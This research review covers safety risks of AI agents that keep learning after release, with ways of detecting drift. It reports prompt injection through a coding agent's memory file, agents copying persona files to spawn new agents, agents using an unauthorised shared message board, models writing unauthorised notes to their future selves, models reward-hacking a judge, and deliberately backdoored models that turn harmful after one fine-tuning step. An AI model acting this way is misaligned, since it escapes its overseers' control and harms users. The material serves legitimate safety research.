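Skill files tell an agent how to do particular jobs, and people or the agent itself may edit them often. Most edits are harmless, so a risky one is easy to overlook. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (Leshin, Shah and Timmis, 2026) presents a way to score each edit for a chosen trait and tests it on data-seeking, a tendency to look for passwords and other sensitive information.

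The method uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers (4,096 of them here) so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It embeds the old and new versions of a file, scales both lists to length 1 and subtracts the old from the new. It then scales the difference to length 1 as well. If *d* is the result, the score is

*d* · *w* + *b*

The trait vector *w* and the constant *b* come from a linear regression on edits labeled from −1 (strongly protects data) to +1 (strongly seeks data).

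For these examples, the researchers took 63 publicly available skills and wrote an altered version of each that was clearly more or less data-seeking. Five skills got both kinds, which made 68 pairs. The researchers labelled some pairs themselves and checked and corrected Claude Opus 4.6's labels for the rest. They predicted each pair's score using only the other 67.

The method got the direction of the change right in 62 of 68 pairs (91.2%). Its ranking of the edits matched the labels fairly well (correlation 0.82). All six errors had scores close to zero. A set of rules that searched for suspicious words got 63.2% right, partly because no rule applied to 14 of the edits. GPT-5.4 got all 68 right just by reading the edits.

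Given that last result, the method's advantages are mainly speed and consistency. Leshin and colleagues argue that a fixed formula always gives the same edit the same score and needs little enough computation to run constantly, while a language model may be preferable when a high-stakes decision depends on the answer. They also ran the method on a working engineering assistant. It gave its largest score to an edit that gave a skill substantial new functions for remote logins and setting up virtual machines, a change an administrator would want to know about.

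The test is easier than real use because every edit in it clearly changed the trait, whereas most real edits leave the trait alone. The 91.2% figure therefore gives little idea of how many false alarms to expect. The results also cover only one trait and skills from one collection. A person has to review each new skill because there is no earlier version to compare it with. An attacker could also write an edit that avoids a high score.

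Drift is harder to measure than a single edit. Leshin and colleagues suggest adding up a skill's scores over time to estimate its current level of the trait. But the method scales every difference to length 1, so a minor edit can count as much as a complete rewrite, and many trivial edits could add up to a worrying total. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with *w* = (0.1, 0.3) and *b* = 0. An edit that moved a file from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6) would score about 0.25, while one that moved it less than a third as far, to (0.98, 0.20), would score about 0.29.

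Combining the skills into one figure for the whole agent is also difficult. If skill *i* has a probability *p*ᵢ of causing a violation, and the skills are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

*R* = 1 − Π(1 − *p*ᵢ)

For 50 skills with a 2% risk each, *R* is 64%. The researchers prefer a version that averages the risks, weighted by how often the agent uses each skill, which gives 2%. But this average measures the risk from a typical use, so it could stay low while the agent gained more ways to cause harm.

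### The case for keeping lessons in text

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that the risks of continual learning are much smaller when people can read the updates and when the updates can't take an agent arbitrarily far from the version developers tested. Keeping notes as text makes the first condition easier to meet, because a person or a monitoring model can read the notes as well as watch the agent's actions, and an operator can correct or delete bad notes. A filter can also check both what the agent saw and what it decided to keep.

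An operator gets these benefits only if they control who can write to the files. Leshin and colleagues cite a March 2026 demonstration by Cisco researchers in which malicious instructions in the memory file of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, changed the agent's behaviour across sessions and projects. The agent treated everything in the file as authoritative.

Text is also easy to copy. In a scenario the essay takes from the writer Egg Syntax, an agent copies the files that define its personality and uses them to start new agents. If everything an agent has learned is in such files, it can reproduce this way without stealing any weights. The essay describes this as one way text could be more dangerous than weight updates, but describes shared memories in a form people can't read as a greater concern.

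Agents that keep everything in text may also perform worse. *SIA-W* describes a system that first improved an agent's tools, prompts and surrounding software, then trained the model's weights on feedback from the task. On a test of classifying legal charges, the combination did 16 percentage points better than improving the software alone. In the comparison by Mirtaheri and colleagues, adding weight updates to stored transcripts raised success by only 2.2 points, so the performance lost by using text alone seems to vary a lot with the task.

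Steven Byrnes, whom the essay quotes, makes a stronger claim about what Byrnes calls open-ended continual learning. Humans have done something like this since 30,000 BC, inventing new fields and then further fields that build on them, with no outside help. Byrnes believes language models can't do this at all. If they can, Byrnes argues, they will have to keep updating their weights, because they already perform poorly on large bodies of interconnected material unlike anything in their original training. Holding centuries of new knowledge in the input alone would be an extreme case of the same problem.

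Byrnes infers this from a known weakness but does not test it directly. Even if the argument is right, text could be enough for ordinary office work, because few jobs require anyone to invent a series of new fields. The essay roughly agrees that readable updates may be enough for most learning on the job, while the hardest research, such as work on mathematics or cancer, may need unlimited changes to the weights. Companies might then keep the research agents for internal use and release tested snapshots of them to the public. Competition could upset this arrangement if someone released a much more capable open-source agent that learned without limits.

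### Values revised by reflection

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* also suggests that an agent might change its values by thinking about them. In one form of this, which Richard Ngo calls value systematization, the agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. For example, a person with ordinary moral views might become a utilitarian, who cares mainly about maximising welfare. The new principle gives clear answers where the old views conflicted. It could lead the person to care more about animals, but an extreme version could also lead to conclusions that almost everyone finds appalling.

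Several things could prompt an agent to do this:

- Its goals may conflict. An agent that is supposed to be both helpful and harmless has to decide which matters more when it can't be both.
- It may face a new situation in which people have no settled preferences for it to follow.
- Its developer may encourage reflection. Anthropic's constitution for Claude expresses the hope that the model will examine its core values and come to endorse them.
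- Its picture of the world may change. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that personal identity involves nothing beyond psychological continuity, and argued from this that it makes no sense to care greatly about one's own future welfare and not at all about other people's. An AI that valued conscious welfare and then decided that consciousness doesn't exist would face a similar question about what to value.

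Such reflection matters more when an agent has lasting memory, because the agent can save its conclusions about its goals and start every later session from the revised view.

One objection is that an agent can think about how to achieve a goal without asking whether the goal is worthwhile. The essay replies that planning involves questioning subgoals, and that this habit may sometimes extend to larger goals. It concedes that several other researchers disagree about how likely this is, and strong character training might keep the agent's main values in place however much it reflects.

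The support for this hypothesis consists of arguments and human examples. The closest experiment so far is the earlier one on the moral status of AI systems, but there the model got its new belief from the researcher rather than by reflecting. A more direct test would be to train a model to pursue two goals in different situations, then put it in a situation that involved both goals. The experimenter could let the model record how it resolved the conflict and check whether the resolution still affected its behaviour weeks later.

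### Spread through shared memory

When many agents share a memory, a change in one can reach the others. Coding agents that work together on a task already share a file of instructions. The essay summarises Alex Mallen's argument that some values would spread through shared memory more readily than others. An agent that wants long-term influence has a reason to write notes that give future agents the same aim, while other agents have no particular reason to pass on their values. Over many rounds of writing and reading, influence-seeking values could become more common even if they started out rare. Mallen also argues that most such values are dangerous.

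A weaker version of this spread has already happened through people. The essay cites Adele Lopez's account of chatbot personas that persuaded users to start the same persona in other conversations and to post text online that would help others do so.

Agents can also influence each other directly. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with a group of agents, sometimes as attackers, and unsafe practices passed from one agent to another. According to The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email*, the six agents talked to each other on Discord and could rewrite their own configuration files. METR's *Hugging Face incident report* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents shared an unauthorised message board and that some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the "collective".

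A single agent can also leave itself instructions for later work. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that during training some OpenAI models put unauthorised instructions into the summaries they would use to continue long tasks.

These cases are good evidence that instructions and habits can spread through shared text, but weaker evidence that values can. Language models generally act on the text in their input, so an agent may copy another's bad practice without any lasting change in its own tendencies. Mallen's argument also predicts that influence-seeking values will spread faster than others, but none of these cases compares the two. A researcher could test this by adding invented values to a shared memory, making only some of them give agents a reason to spread them, and counting how many agents later showed each value.

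While the change exists only in shared notes, an operator can remove it by deleting them, and a record of which agent wrote each note would help trace the source. Deleting the notes is no longer enough once a developer trains the next model on the agents' output. Filtering out every message that mentions the unwanted value before training may not be enough either, because of subliminal learning.

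## Using a frozen copy and saved checkpoints to detect drift

With a saved checkpoint, developers can compare the old model with the new one without first guessing what went wrong. Tests alone reveal a change in values only if someone thinks of the right question. Developers can also use the checkpoint during training to keep the model close to its earlier behaviour.

### The KL penalty during training

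To discourage reward hacking, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from a frozen reference model, so that training maximises

E[*r*] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

Here *r* is the reward for an answer, E is the average over prompts and the model's own answers, π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference. The number β sets the price of each nat of divergence. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reference is often the model as it was before reinforcement learning began, and software often estimates the penalty token by token as

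β (log π(token) − log π_ref(token))

If the reference gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the model now gives it 0.6, the natural logarithms of the two probabilities differ by about 1.1. With β at 0.1, writing that token lowers the reward by about 0.11.

The ideal solution multiplies the reference's probability for each answer by e^(*r*/β), then rescales so that the total is 1. For example, if the reference answers a question correctly half the time, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, then with β = 1 the ideal model is right 73% of the time and is 0.11 nats from the reference. With β = 0.25, it is right 98% of the time and is 0.60 nats away. A lower β therefore allows more learning and more drift. At β = 0 the reference has no effect, which *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes can lead to catastrophic forgetting. *APO* (2025) found the same trade-off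 in models that process images and text. Without the penalty they learned to reason faster, but with it they did better on general benchmarks.

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, used the ideal solution to work out what happens to safety. If safe and unsafe answers are equally likely to earn the reward, the share of safe answers doesn't change. For example, if 90% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones are safe, favouring the correct ones still leaves 90% safe. In other cases, the change is at most

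√( Σ π² / π_ref − 1 )

where the sum runs over the possible answers. If refusals of some request fall from 90% to 88%, the formula gives a limit of 6.7 percentage points. If they fall to 60%, the limit is 100 points, which rules out nothing. In tests on models of 7 and 32 billion weights, training on mathematics and code maintained or improved safety.

The theory describes a model that has reached the ideal solution. In practice, the penalty also covers only the training prompts, which is probably why it barely protected refusals in Bach and colleagues' experiments.

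### Dropping the penalty or moving the reference

Some recent methods leave the penalty out. *DAPO* (2025) argues that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it started, so there is no need to hold it back. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested when this is safe. They trained two small Qwen 2.5 models on school mathematics. In some runs a fixed rule checked the answers, and in others a language model judged them. These are the shares of test problems solved:

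| Training | Rule, 0.5 billion weights | Rule, 1.5 billion | Judge, 0.5 billion | Judge, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty reduced accuracy, slightly in some cases and clearly in others, when training used a fixed rule, but leaving the penalty out was disastrous for the larger model when the judge could be fooled. Models won over the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags.

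Gradient regularisation did best throughout. It steers training away from solutions where a small change in the weights would sharply change the reward, because exploits tend to have this property. But it uses no reference model and doesn't limit how far the model moves, so a developer who uses it still needs another way to detect drift.

Another approach keeps the penalty but replaces the reference from time to time. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA used a very small β of 0.0001 and reset the reference to the current model when validation scores fell or stopped improving. The paper argues that a fixed reference penalises useful changes along with harmful ones, and that the penalty can eventually outweigh the reward. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) also uses resets, and reports that performance dropped substantially without them and the penalty.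 In a summarisation task, Ackermann and colleagues found that resets raised one model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% but left another's almost unchanged at about 82%.

Resets also let the model move further from the original. The ideal solution after one stage multiplies the original probabilities by e^(*r*/β), and each later stage multiplies by the same factor again. After *i* stages, the ideal model is therefore the same as if it had been trained once with a penalty of β/*i* against the original. In the example with β = 1, one stage takes the model from 50% correct to 73%, and ten stages take it to 99.995%. The last stage's penalty measures only the distance from the most recent reset, so a developer who uses resets should save the original separately for later comparison.

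### Comparing with the original, not yesterday's version

Suppose a company retrains its model every night and runs a fixed set of harmful requests on the old and new versions. It rejects the new version if the refusal rate has fallen by more than 0.5 percentage points. A model that loses exactly 0.5 points each time will pass for 60 nights, while its refusal rate falls from 99% to 69%. If the company compared each version with the original and allowed a total fall of two points, it would stop the fifth update.

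Small falls are also hard to measure. With 1,000 requests per version, chance can easily shift the measured difference by half a point, so one night's decline may look like noise. A fall of several points from the original version is much easier to recognise.

With KL divergence the gap between the two comparisons is even wider. For a small change of size δ in a given direction, the divergence is roughly *c*δ², where *c* depends on the model. After *n* equal steps in the same direction, it is

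*c*(*n*δ)² = *n*² · *c*δ²

Fifty nightly updates of 0.001 nats each, all in the same direction, would therefore take the model about 2,500 × 0.001 = 2.5 nats from the original, although the formula is only a rough guide at that distance. If the updates went in unrelated directions, they would partly cancel, and the expected total would be about 0.05 nats. A distance from the original far greater than the sum of the nightly distances therefore suggests that the updates have been pushing the model in a consistent direction.

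The nightly comparison is still worth running, since it shows when a sudden fault appeared.

### Drift limits that trigger new tests

The drift limit that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes would also automatically trigger a new evaluation when the deployed model has moved too far from the tested version. KL divergence suits this purpose because it takes little compute to measure after every update and only has to show that the model needs retesting. The developer should set separate limits for different kinds of prompt, so that thousands of unchanged answers about cooking don't hide a change in answers about weapons.

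The re-testing can still let the model drift, though more slowly. If a company fully tests its model every three months, allows the refusal rate to fall by two points each time and then treats the new version as the reference, the rate can fall by eight points a year. The company therefore has to keep comparing new versions with the first approved one, even after later versions pass.

Repeated tests can also lose their value. Chan warns in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that a model that keeps learning may overfit to evaluations it meets repeatedly, especially if the results feed into its training. Keeping the test questions out of the training data doesn't fully solve this, because a company that makes many candidate updates and releases only those that pass is still selecting for good test results. The company can reduce the problem by holding back some questions and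 using them only when a drift alarm goes off.

### Update logs and rollback

When a test finds a problem, the developer needs to know which update caused it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes detailed logs of what a model learned after release. To help trace a fault, each entry would need to identify the update's starting checkpoint, training data, reward and settings.

In the nightly example, suppose the company discovers the problem when refusals have fallen to 69%. If it saved all 60 checkpoints and the decline was steady, it can find the first one below 95% with about six tests, by testing the middle checkpoint and halving the range each time. It can then use the log to see what the training data from those nights had in common. This may not reveal the cause, because every batch may have contributed a little, and as subliminal learning shows, the data that carries a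 trait can look like ordinary numbers.

Saving every checkpoint also takes space. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, so an update every five hours would produce almost ten terabytes a day. A company might delete most of the older copies but should keep the original and every version that passed a full evaluation.

The sooner someone notices a decline, the less learning a rollback loses. With a two-point limit in the nightly example, the company would lose at most a few nights of learning. If it notices only after 60 nights, it has to give up almost two months of updates or return to a version that is already partly damaged. It could restore the original and retrain it on the logged data to recover the lost knowledge, but if that data caused the decline, the decline will probably return.

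A rollback also doesn't undo what the faulty version did. Code it wrote stays in customers' products, notes it saved stay in agents' memories, and other developers may have trained models on its answers. The restored version may be faulty too, because comparing a model with a checkpoint can't reveal a fault the checkpoint already had.

### Separating stable and changeable parts

Developers could avoid some of these problems if a model kept its safety behaviour in one part and learned with another, but today's language models are not divided this way. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative calls such a division compartmentalisation and suggests that regulators might require it.

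LoRA leaves the original weights frozen, so a developer can restore the original model exactly by removing the added weights. But while the added weights are in place, they can change the model's behaviour on any subject. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train LLaMA 3.1 8B on 1,000 examples of subtly bad professional advice, and 29.2% of its answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned.

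Chan takes a possible model from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who pictured a person's beliefs as a web. Logic and fundamental values lie near the centre and rarely change, while beliefs at the edge change readily with experience. Chan asks whether methods such as elastic weight consolidation could give a neural network a similar protected core, and how to ensure that it holds the right beliefs.

Even a protected core might not be enough to preserve refusals. Cao and colleagues found that models which had stopped refusing harmful requests could still distinguish them from harmless ones. If the stable part only recognised harmful requests, the changeable part could learn to ignore its output. The protection would have to cover the whole path from recognising a harmful request to refusing it.

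### Measuring traits inside the model

Another way to compare two versions is to look at the network's internal activity. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares ordinary evaluation to a driving test for a car that keeps modifying itself afterwards. Inspecting the internals would be like checking that the brakes are still connected. In principle, a developer could do this after every batch of updates and find damage before it affected the model's answers. However, the Initiative says methods for tracking a mechanism through learning are not yet mature.

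Persona vectors are one attempt. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, explain how the method works. The researcher chooses a trait, such as flattery, and has the model answer questions under instructions that encourage it and under instructions that discourage it. A judge discards answers that are incoherent or don't follow the instructions. The persona vector is

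*v* = (average activity with the trait) − (average activity without it)

Adding *v* to the network's activity makes the model express the trait more strongly. A developer can monitor a later checkpoint by measuring how far its activity has moved along *v*.

Nghiem and colleagues built a monitor from seven similar directions, for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, openness to correction, sycophancy and confidence. They found each direction in the original model and kept it fixed. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the current checkpoint and measured how far it had moved along each direction. The monitor reads the model's activity just before the answer starts, so it should be harder for a model to pass by writing cautious answers when it recognises a test.

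The researchers calibrated the monitor on four fine-tuning datasets, where they knew how often each checkpoint gave misaligned answers. They then tested it on three other datasets, using four models of 7 to 9 billion weights. Of the 468 new checkpoints, 217 were dangerous, meaning more than 6% of their answers were misaligned. The monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the rest. In 20 of the 24 training runs that became dangerous, it gave a warning at the same time as the behaviour test or earlier.

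These are good results for a check that takes little compute, but to calibrate it, a developer must first make misaligned versions of its own model. The monitor may need recalibrating for a different model, training method or length of training. It was also trained on answers to standard questions, without the cues that trigger conditional misalignment, so it could miss a model that misbehaves only when asked for Python code.

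The experiments also show that distance alone is a poor guide to misalignment. Checkpoints from two LLaMA training runs had moved almost equally far along the main direction of change, but 4.0% of one checkpoint's answers were misaligned, compared with 29.2% of the other's. Harmless training could also move a model a long way. The pattern across all seven traits separated the dangerous cases from the harmless ones better than any single distance.

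### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

A developer using persona vectors has to choose the traits in advance. Model diffing can find changes that nobody thought to look for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines it as looking for differences in the features or circuits of two models.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues ran a base model and its fine-tuned version on the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts. They averaged the difference in activations at each position, then translated the averages into related words. They also added an amplified copy of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary questions, which made its answers resemble the fine-tuning data.

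An AI agent based on GPT-5 then used this information to work out what the training was about. Across 33 fine-tuned models of 1 to 32 billion weights, it identified the broad aim in 91% of cases after sending five prompts to each pair of models. An agent that could send 50 prompts but had no information about the internals identified it in 39%. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning, the comparison produced the words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

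The method worked much less well on broader training. When Minder and colleagues mixed the narrow data with an equal amount of ordinary web text, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the general subject. Training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot left little or no readable trace. Most real updates contain many kinds of data, so the method would probably find less in them than in these experiments.

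*Diff Mining* (2026) compares only the models' outputs, looking for words that the fine-tuned model has become more likely to write across many ordinary texts. Another approach subtracts one model's weights from the other's and translates the main directions of change into words.

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared all three on copies of Qwen3.5-4B with backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only after a trigger. One model brought up whales whenever a prompt contained a certain code. The best weight comparison ranked a word naming the hidden behaviour in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The researchers already knew which word to look for, but an auditor would have to notice it in the list.

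In half of those settings, the training had also penalised the model for moving away from its base on prompts without the trigger. The methods that compare outputs or activity on ordinary text then mostly failed, while the weight comparison was largely unaffected. A developer who uses the KL penalty on ordinary prompts might therefore unintentionally remove the traces that would reveal a change on unusual ones.

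The weight comparison can fail too. The units inside a network layer have no natural order, so someone can shuffle them, along with their connections, without changing any of the model's answers. The weights then look very different, and the real change is hard to find. An ordinary update wouldn't do this, so the problem matters less to a developer checking its own updates than to someone checking a model from a stranger. Petrowitsch and colleagues found no method that withstood both kinds of disguise.

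They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. Two results that had looked like successful detections also appeared in the controls. An auditor who compares a model only with its base model can therefore mistake a side effect of fine-tuning for the change they are looking for.

### Certifying a safe region of weights

All of these methods check for damage after an update. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates in advance which updates are safe. The method sets a lower and an upper limit for every weight, forming a box around the current model, and proves that any model inside the box will reach a required score on a chosen test.

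For example, a classifier might call a text harmful if 2*w*₁ + *w*₂ is positive. If the box allows *w*₁ to be between 0.8 and 1.2 and *w*₂ between −0.5 and −0.3, the total is at least 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1, so every model in the box classifies this text as harmful. The method makes a similar worst-case calculation for each test example, layer by layer, and enlarges the box as far as the required score allows. If a later update would raise *w*₁ to 1.5, the method sets it to 1.2 instead.

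The guarantee holds whatever data or training method produced the update. It also can't weaken over many nightly updates, because every version has to stay inside the original box. When the model learns another task, the method calculates a second box and keeps only their overlap.

The test examples are only a sample, so the required score needs a safety margin. With 1,000 independent examples and 95% confidence, the margin is

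√( ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 1,000) ) ≈ 0.039

To guarantee 90% accuracy in general, every model in the box would have to score at least 93.9% on the sample.

So far the method works only on small networks. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified every weight of a handwritten-digit classifier with two small convolutional layers and one further layer. For ResNet18, a larger image network, they froze everything except the final classifier. For language, they certified a single layer that used the output of a frozen large language model to detect hate speech or judge sentiment. They did not certify a model that writes text. The worst-case estimates become looser as a network gets deeper or wider, so in a large model the early layers would have almost no freedom to change.

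A safe box can also leave too little room for learning. In one digit experiment, the model reached only 20% accuracy on its second task. Accuracy rose to 73% when the researchers used some examples of that task to choose which weights could change more. A company that updates its model with the news can't get examples of tomorrow's news in advance, but last month's might be similar enough to help.

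### When the reference goes out of date

The main objection to a frozen reference is that it ages, since every correct new answer adds to the distance.

Suppose the original model gives the name of a new prime minister a probability of 0.05% and the updated model gives it 99%, with the old name getting the rest in both cases. The divergence on that question is about 7.5 nats, so if one test prompt in a hundred is like this, it adds 0.075 nats to the average. If another one in a hundred is a harmful request that the updated model refuses 60% of the time, down from 90%, that adds only 0.003 nats. The change of prime minister would set off the alarm, and a developer who raised the limit to allow for it would make the loss of refusals even harder to detect.

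Developers can measure facts and values separately. For facts, the developer keeps an up-to-date list of correct answers and doesn't need the old model. For values, the developer compares the new model with the original on questions whose right answers shouldn't have changed. The seven trait directions offer some support for this approach, since they came from the original model and could still distinguish dangerous from harmless training. But those models had trained on only 1,000 examples, which is very different from training on years of news.

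The tools used to measure drift also become outdated as the model changes. Moskvoretskii and colleagues took persona vectors from checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B saved throughout its original training. Vectors taken just 0.22% of the way through training could still steer the finished chatbot towards a trait. But the earliest vectors had a similarity of only about 0.3 to the final ones, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. An old vector can therefore push a model the right way and still measure the trait poorly. Ordinary updates change a model much less than its original training did, so vectors should become outdated more slowly after release. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which used persona vectors to audit open models, leaves for future research whether its map of traits still holds after fine-tuning.

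Facts and values are also hard to separate in the questions. If a country bans a drug after the reference was saved, an updated model may be right to refuse a request that the original answered, even though its values are the same. Chan suggests testing for consistency when the correct answers change. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change. A developer could similarly check that a chatbot gives the same legal advice to two people who differ only in name. Such tests don't need a current answer key, but they can miss a change that affects every case equally, such as a car ignoring a new law both day and night.

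A developer could also update the reference model without retraining it, by putting the new facts in its input. Any remaining difference between the two models would then be less likely to come from those facts. In the experiment on the moral status of AI systems, a summary of the fictional finding changed the original model's answers about the stolen bitcoin even more than fine-tuning did. The comparison would have suggested that the new belief explained the change in the fine-tuned model, but the developer would still have had to decide whether to release a model that acted on that belief.

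## Whether tests can vouch for a model that will change

Comparing a model with a frozen copy reveals a change only after it has happened. Before release, a developer or regulator needs to know whether a model that behaves well now will still do so after future updates. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, ICML 2026) proves that testing the model's answers can't determine this, however many questions the tester asks.

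### Networks that give the same answers

Bakman and colleagues start from a set of forbidden pairs, each a question and an answer the model must not give, such as a request for bomb-making instructions and a reply that supplies them. A model has static alignment if it gives none of the forbidden answers. It has post-update alignment for a given batch of training data if it still gives none of them after one training step of any size on that batch. A step of size zero changes nothing, so a model with post-update alignment also has static alignment.

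In their first theorem, they prove that static alignment doesn't guarantee post-update alignment, whichever answers are forbidden and whatever the batch contains, subject to some mild mathematical conditions. The theorem's second part is that no black-box test, one that uses only the model's inputs and outputs, can certify post-update alignment, even with unlimited questions.

A network with two weights shows why. It multiplies its input by one weight and then by the other:

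f(x) = w₂w₁x

With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1, the output always equals the input. With w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, it does too, so no question can tell the two networks apart. Now train each one on a single example, x = 1 with the correct answer y = 2, using the loss ½(f − y)² and a learning rate of 0.01. The slope for each weight depends on the other weight:

slope for w₁ = (f − y)w₂x
slope for w₂ = (f − y)w₁x

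The error f − y is −1 in both networks. In the first, both weights rise to 1.01, and the output for x = 1 becomes about 1.02, still far from the target of 2. In the second, w₁ rises only from 10 to 10.001, but w₂ doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, and the output becomes about 2.00, so this network has learned the example.

So far the second network has only learned the correct answer faster. To do harm, the step has to change the answer to some other question, and that takes a wider network. Suppose the input is a pair of numbers, x₁ and x₂, from which the network computes two hidden values:

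h₁ = x₁
h₂ = x₁ − 200x₂

The output is 1·h₁ + 0·h₂, which always equals x₁, so h₂ cannot be detected from the outputs. One training step on the input (1, 0), with the correct answer 2 and the same learning rate, raises the weight on h₂ from 0 to 0.01 and changes the output to roughly 1.03x₁ − 2x₂. The output for (1, 0) barely changes, from 1 to 1.03, but the output for (1, 1) falls from 1 to −0.97, even though x₂ was zero in the training example.

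Bakman and colleagues' proof uses the same idea. They rewrite a network's last layer as two layers and choose the weights so that the answers stay the same, but one training step produces a forbidden answer of their choice. Their second theorem shows that there is no upper limit on how much misbehaviour a model can hide this way. The number of forbidden answers that appear after one step can grow in proportion to the number of hidden units, because each forbidden answer adds an equation that the weights must satisfy and extra hidden units provide more unknowns to solve for.

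Both theorems show that such models can exist, but not how common they are. Nothing in ordinary training would particularly tend to put −200 where the example has it.

### Language models built to fail after one step

To find out whether a real language model could behave like this, Bakman and colleagues trained some to do so. Their training minimised

L(θ; good answers) + L(θ − η∇L(θ; harmless data); bad answers)

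where L is the loss, θ the weights and η the step size. The first term rewards the model for good answers now. The second takes an imaginary training step on harmless data and rewards the resulting model for bad answers. The harmless data consisted of 32 examples from Alpaca, the collection of ordinary requests that appeared in the refusal experiments.

They used this method on Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B for three kinds of failure. The models learned to answer harmful requests, to give false answers to trivia questions, or to reveal facts about invented authors that they were supposed to have forgotten. These are the results before and after one real training step on the same 32 examples, in percent:

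| Measure | Llama, before | Llama, after | Mistral, before | Mistral, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to harmful requests (AdvBench) | 95.4 | 8.5 | 94.8 | 4.4 |
| Safe answers to harmful requests (HarmfulQA) | 94.7 | 42.7 | 97.5 | 46.0 |
| Correct answers to trivia questions | 54.9 | 6.2 | 61.4 | 12.6 |
| Score for revealing private facts | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The same step barely affected an ordinary copy of Llama, which gave safe answers to 97.5% of the AdvBench requests before it and 97.3% after. Trivia accuracy measures honesty only indirectly, since a model that had lost its knowledge would also score badly, but these models had specifically learned to lie.

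Other examples from Alpaca triggered the failure almost as well as those 32, and in most cases so did examples from Dolly, a similar collection. Mathematics problems mostly didn't, and after a step on them the fragile Llama still gave safe answers to 92.3% of the AdvBench requests. But when the researchers built models for a step ten times larger, mathematics problems triggered the failure too. Further harmless training didn't repair the damage. After 200 steps on Alpaca examples it had not seen, the fragile Llama gave safe answers to only 32% of the AdvBench requests.

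The construction failed when the step was ten times smaller. Those models already gave many unsafe answers before the update, so an ordinary test would have caught them.

Bakman and colleagues also tested the prediction that larger models can hide more. They trained Llama-3.2-3B to memorise random sequences that would appear only after an update, and varied the number of trainable weights by using LoRA adapters of rank 2, 4, 8 and 16. The number of sequences the model could hide rose roughly in line with the rank. This supports the theorem, but they only varied the number of trainable weights added to one small model and did not compare models of different sizes.

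The most important limit, which Bakman and colleagues acknowledge, is that they built every fragile model on purpose. They don't claim that standard training often produces such models, and nobody has shown that it does. The more immediate worry is that a saboteur could publish a model that passes every test but starts to misbehave once a company fine-tunes it. Bakman and colleagues cite similar experiments by Gloaguen and colleagues, who studied the problem as an attack.

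They also concede that their language models, unlike the networks in the proof, do not exactly match well-behaved ones, so a thorough enough test might find a difference before the update. They reply that anyone who knows the test questions can add them to the good-behaviour half of the training. That works for a published benchmark, but not for questions the tester has kept secret.

A milder version of the problem occurs without sabotage. Guo and colleagues gave two Llama models extra safety training, and neither produced any unsafe answers on their test. Fine-tuning on the same 100 harmless examples then did much more damage to one model than to the other. Their identical test scores had not reflected this difference in how well the safety training would last. The damage took 25 training steps, though, rather than one.

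### What access to the weights adds

The theorem applies to a tester who can only question the current model. It does not apply to someone with a copy of the weights, who can run an update on the copy and test the result. A single trial step would distinguish the two-weight networks. A tester without the weights could also run this kind of test if the developer sold fine-tuning as a service and allowed questions to the updated model.

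Testers have difficulty knowing which update to try. A trial step on Alpaca would immediately reveal the fragile Llama's weakness, while a small step on mathematics problems would make the model look safe. A tester can use the developer's planned training method and last month's data, but can't test the model on next year's data because it doesn't exist yet.

A short trial can also miss a safety problem that appears with more training data. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the standard Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on 100 Alpaca examples, the share of unsafe answers fell from 6.2% to 2.4%. With 5,000 examples, it rose to 44.8%.

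*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* gives a theoretical reason why damage might start slowly and then accelerate. Suppose only a few directions of change in the weights affect safety, and training on a harmless task starts out at right angles to all of them. The slopes change as the weights move, so the path can bend towards the sensitive directions. Under the paper's assumptions, the distance moved along those directions grows at least as fast as the square of the training time *t*. The damage grows with the square of that distance, so it grows at least as fast as *t*⁴. At a rate of *t*⁴, damage of 0.001 nats after 10 steps would grow 256-fold to about 0.26 nats after 40.

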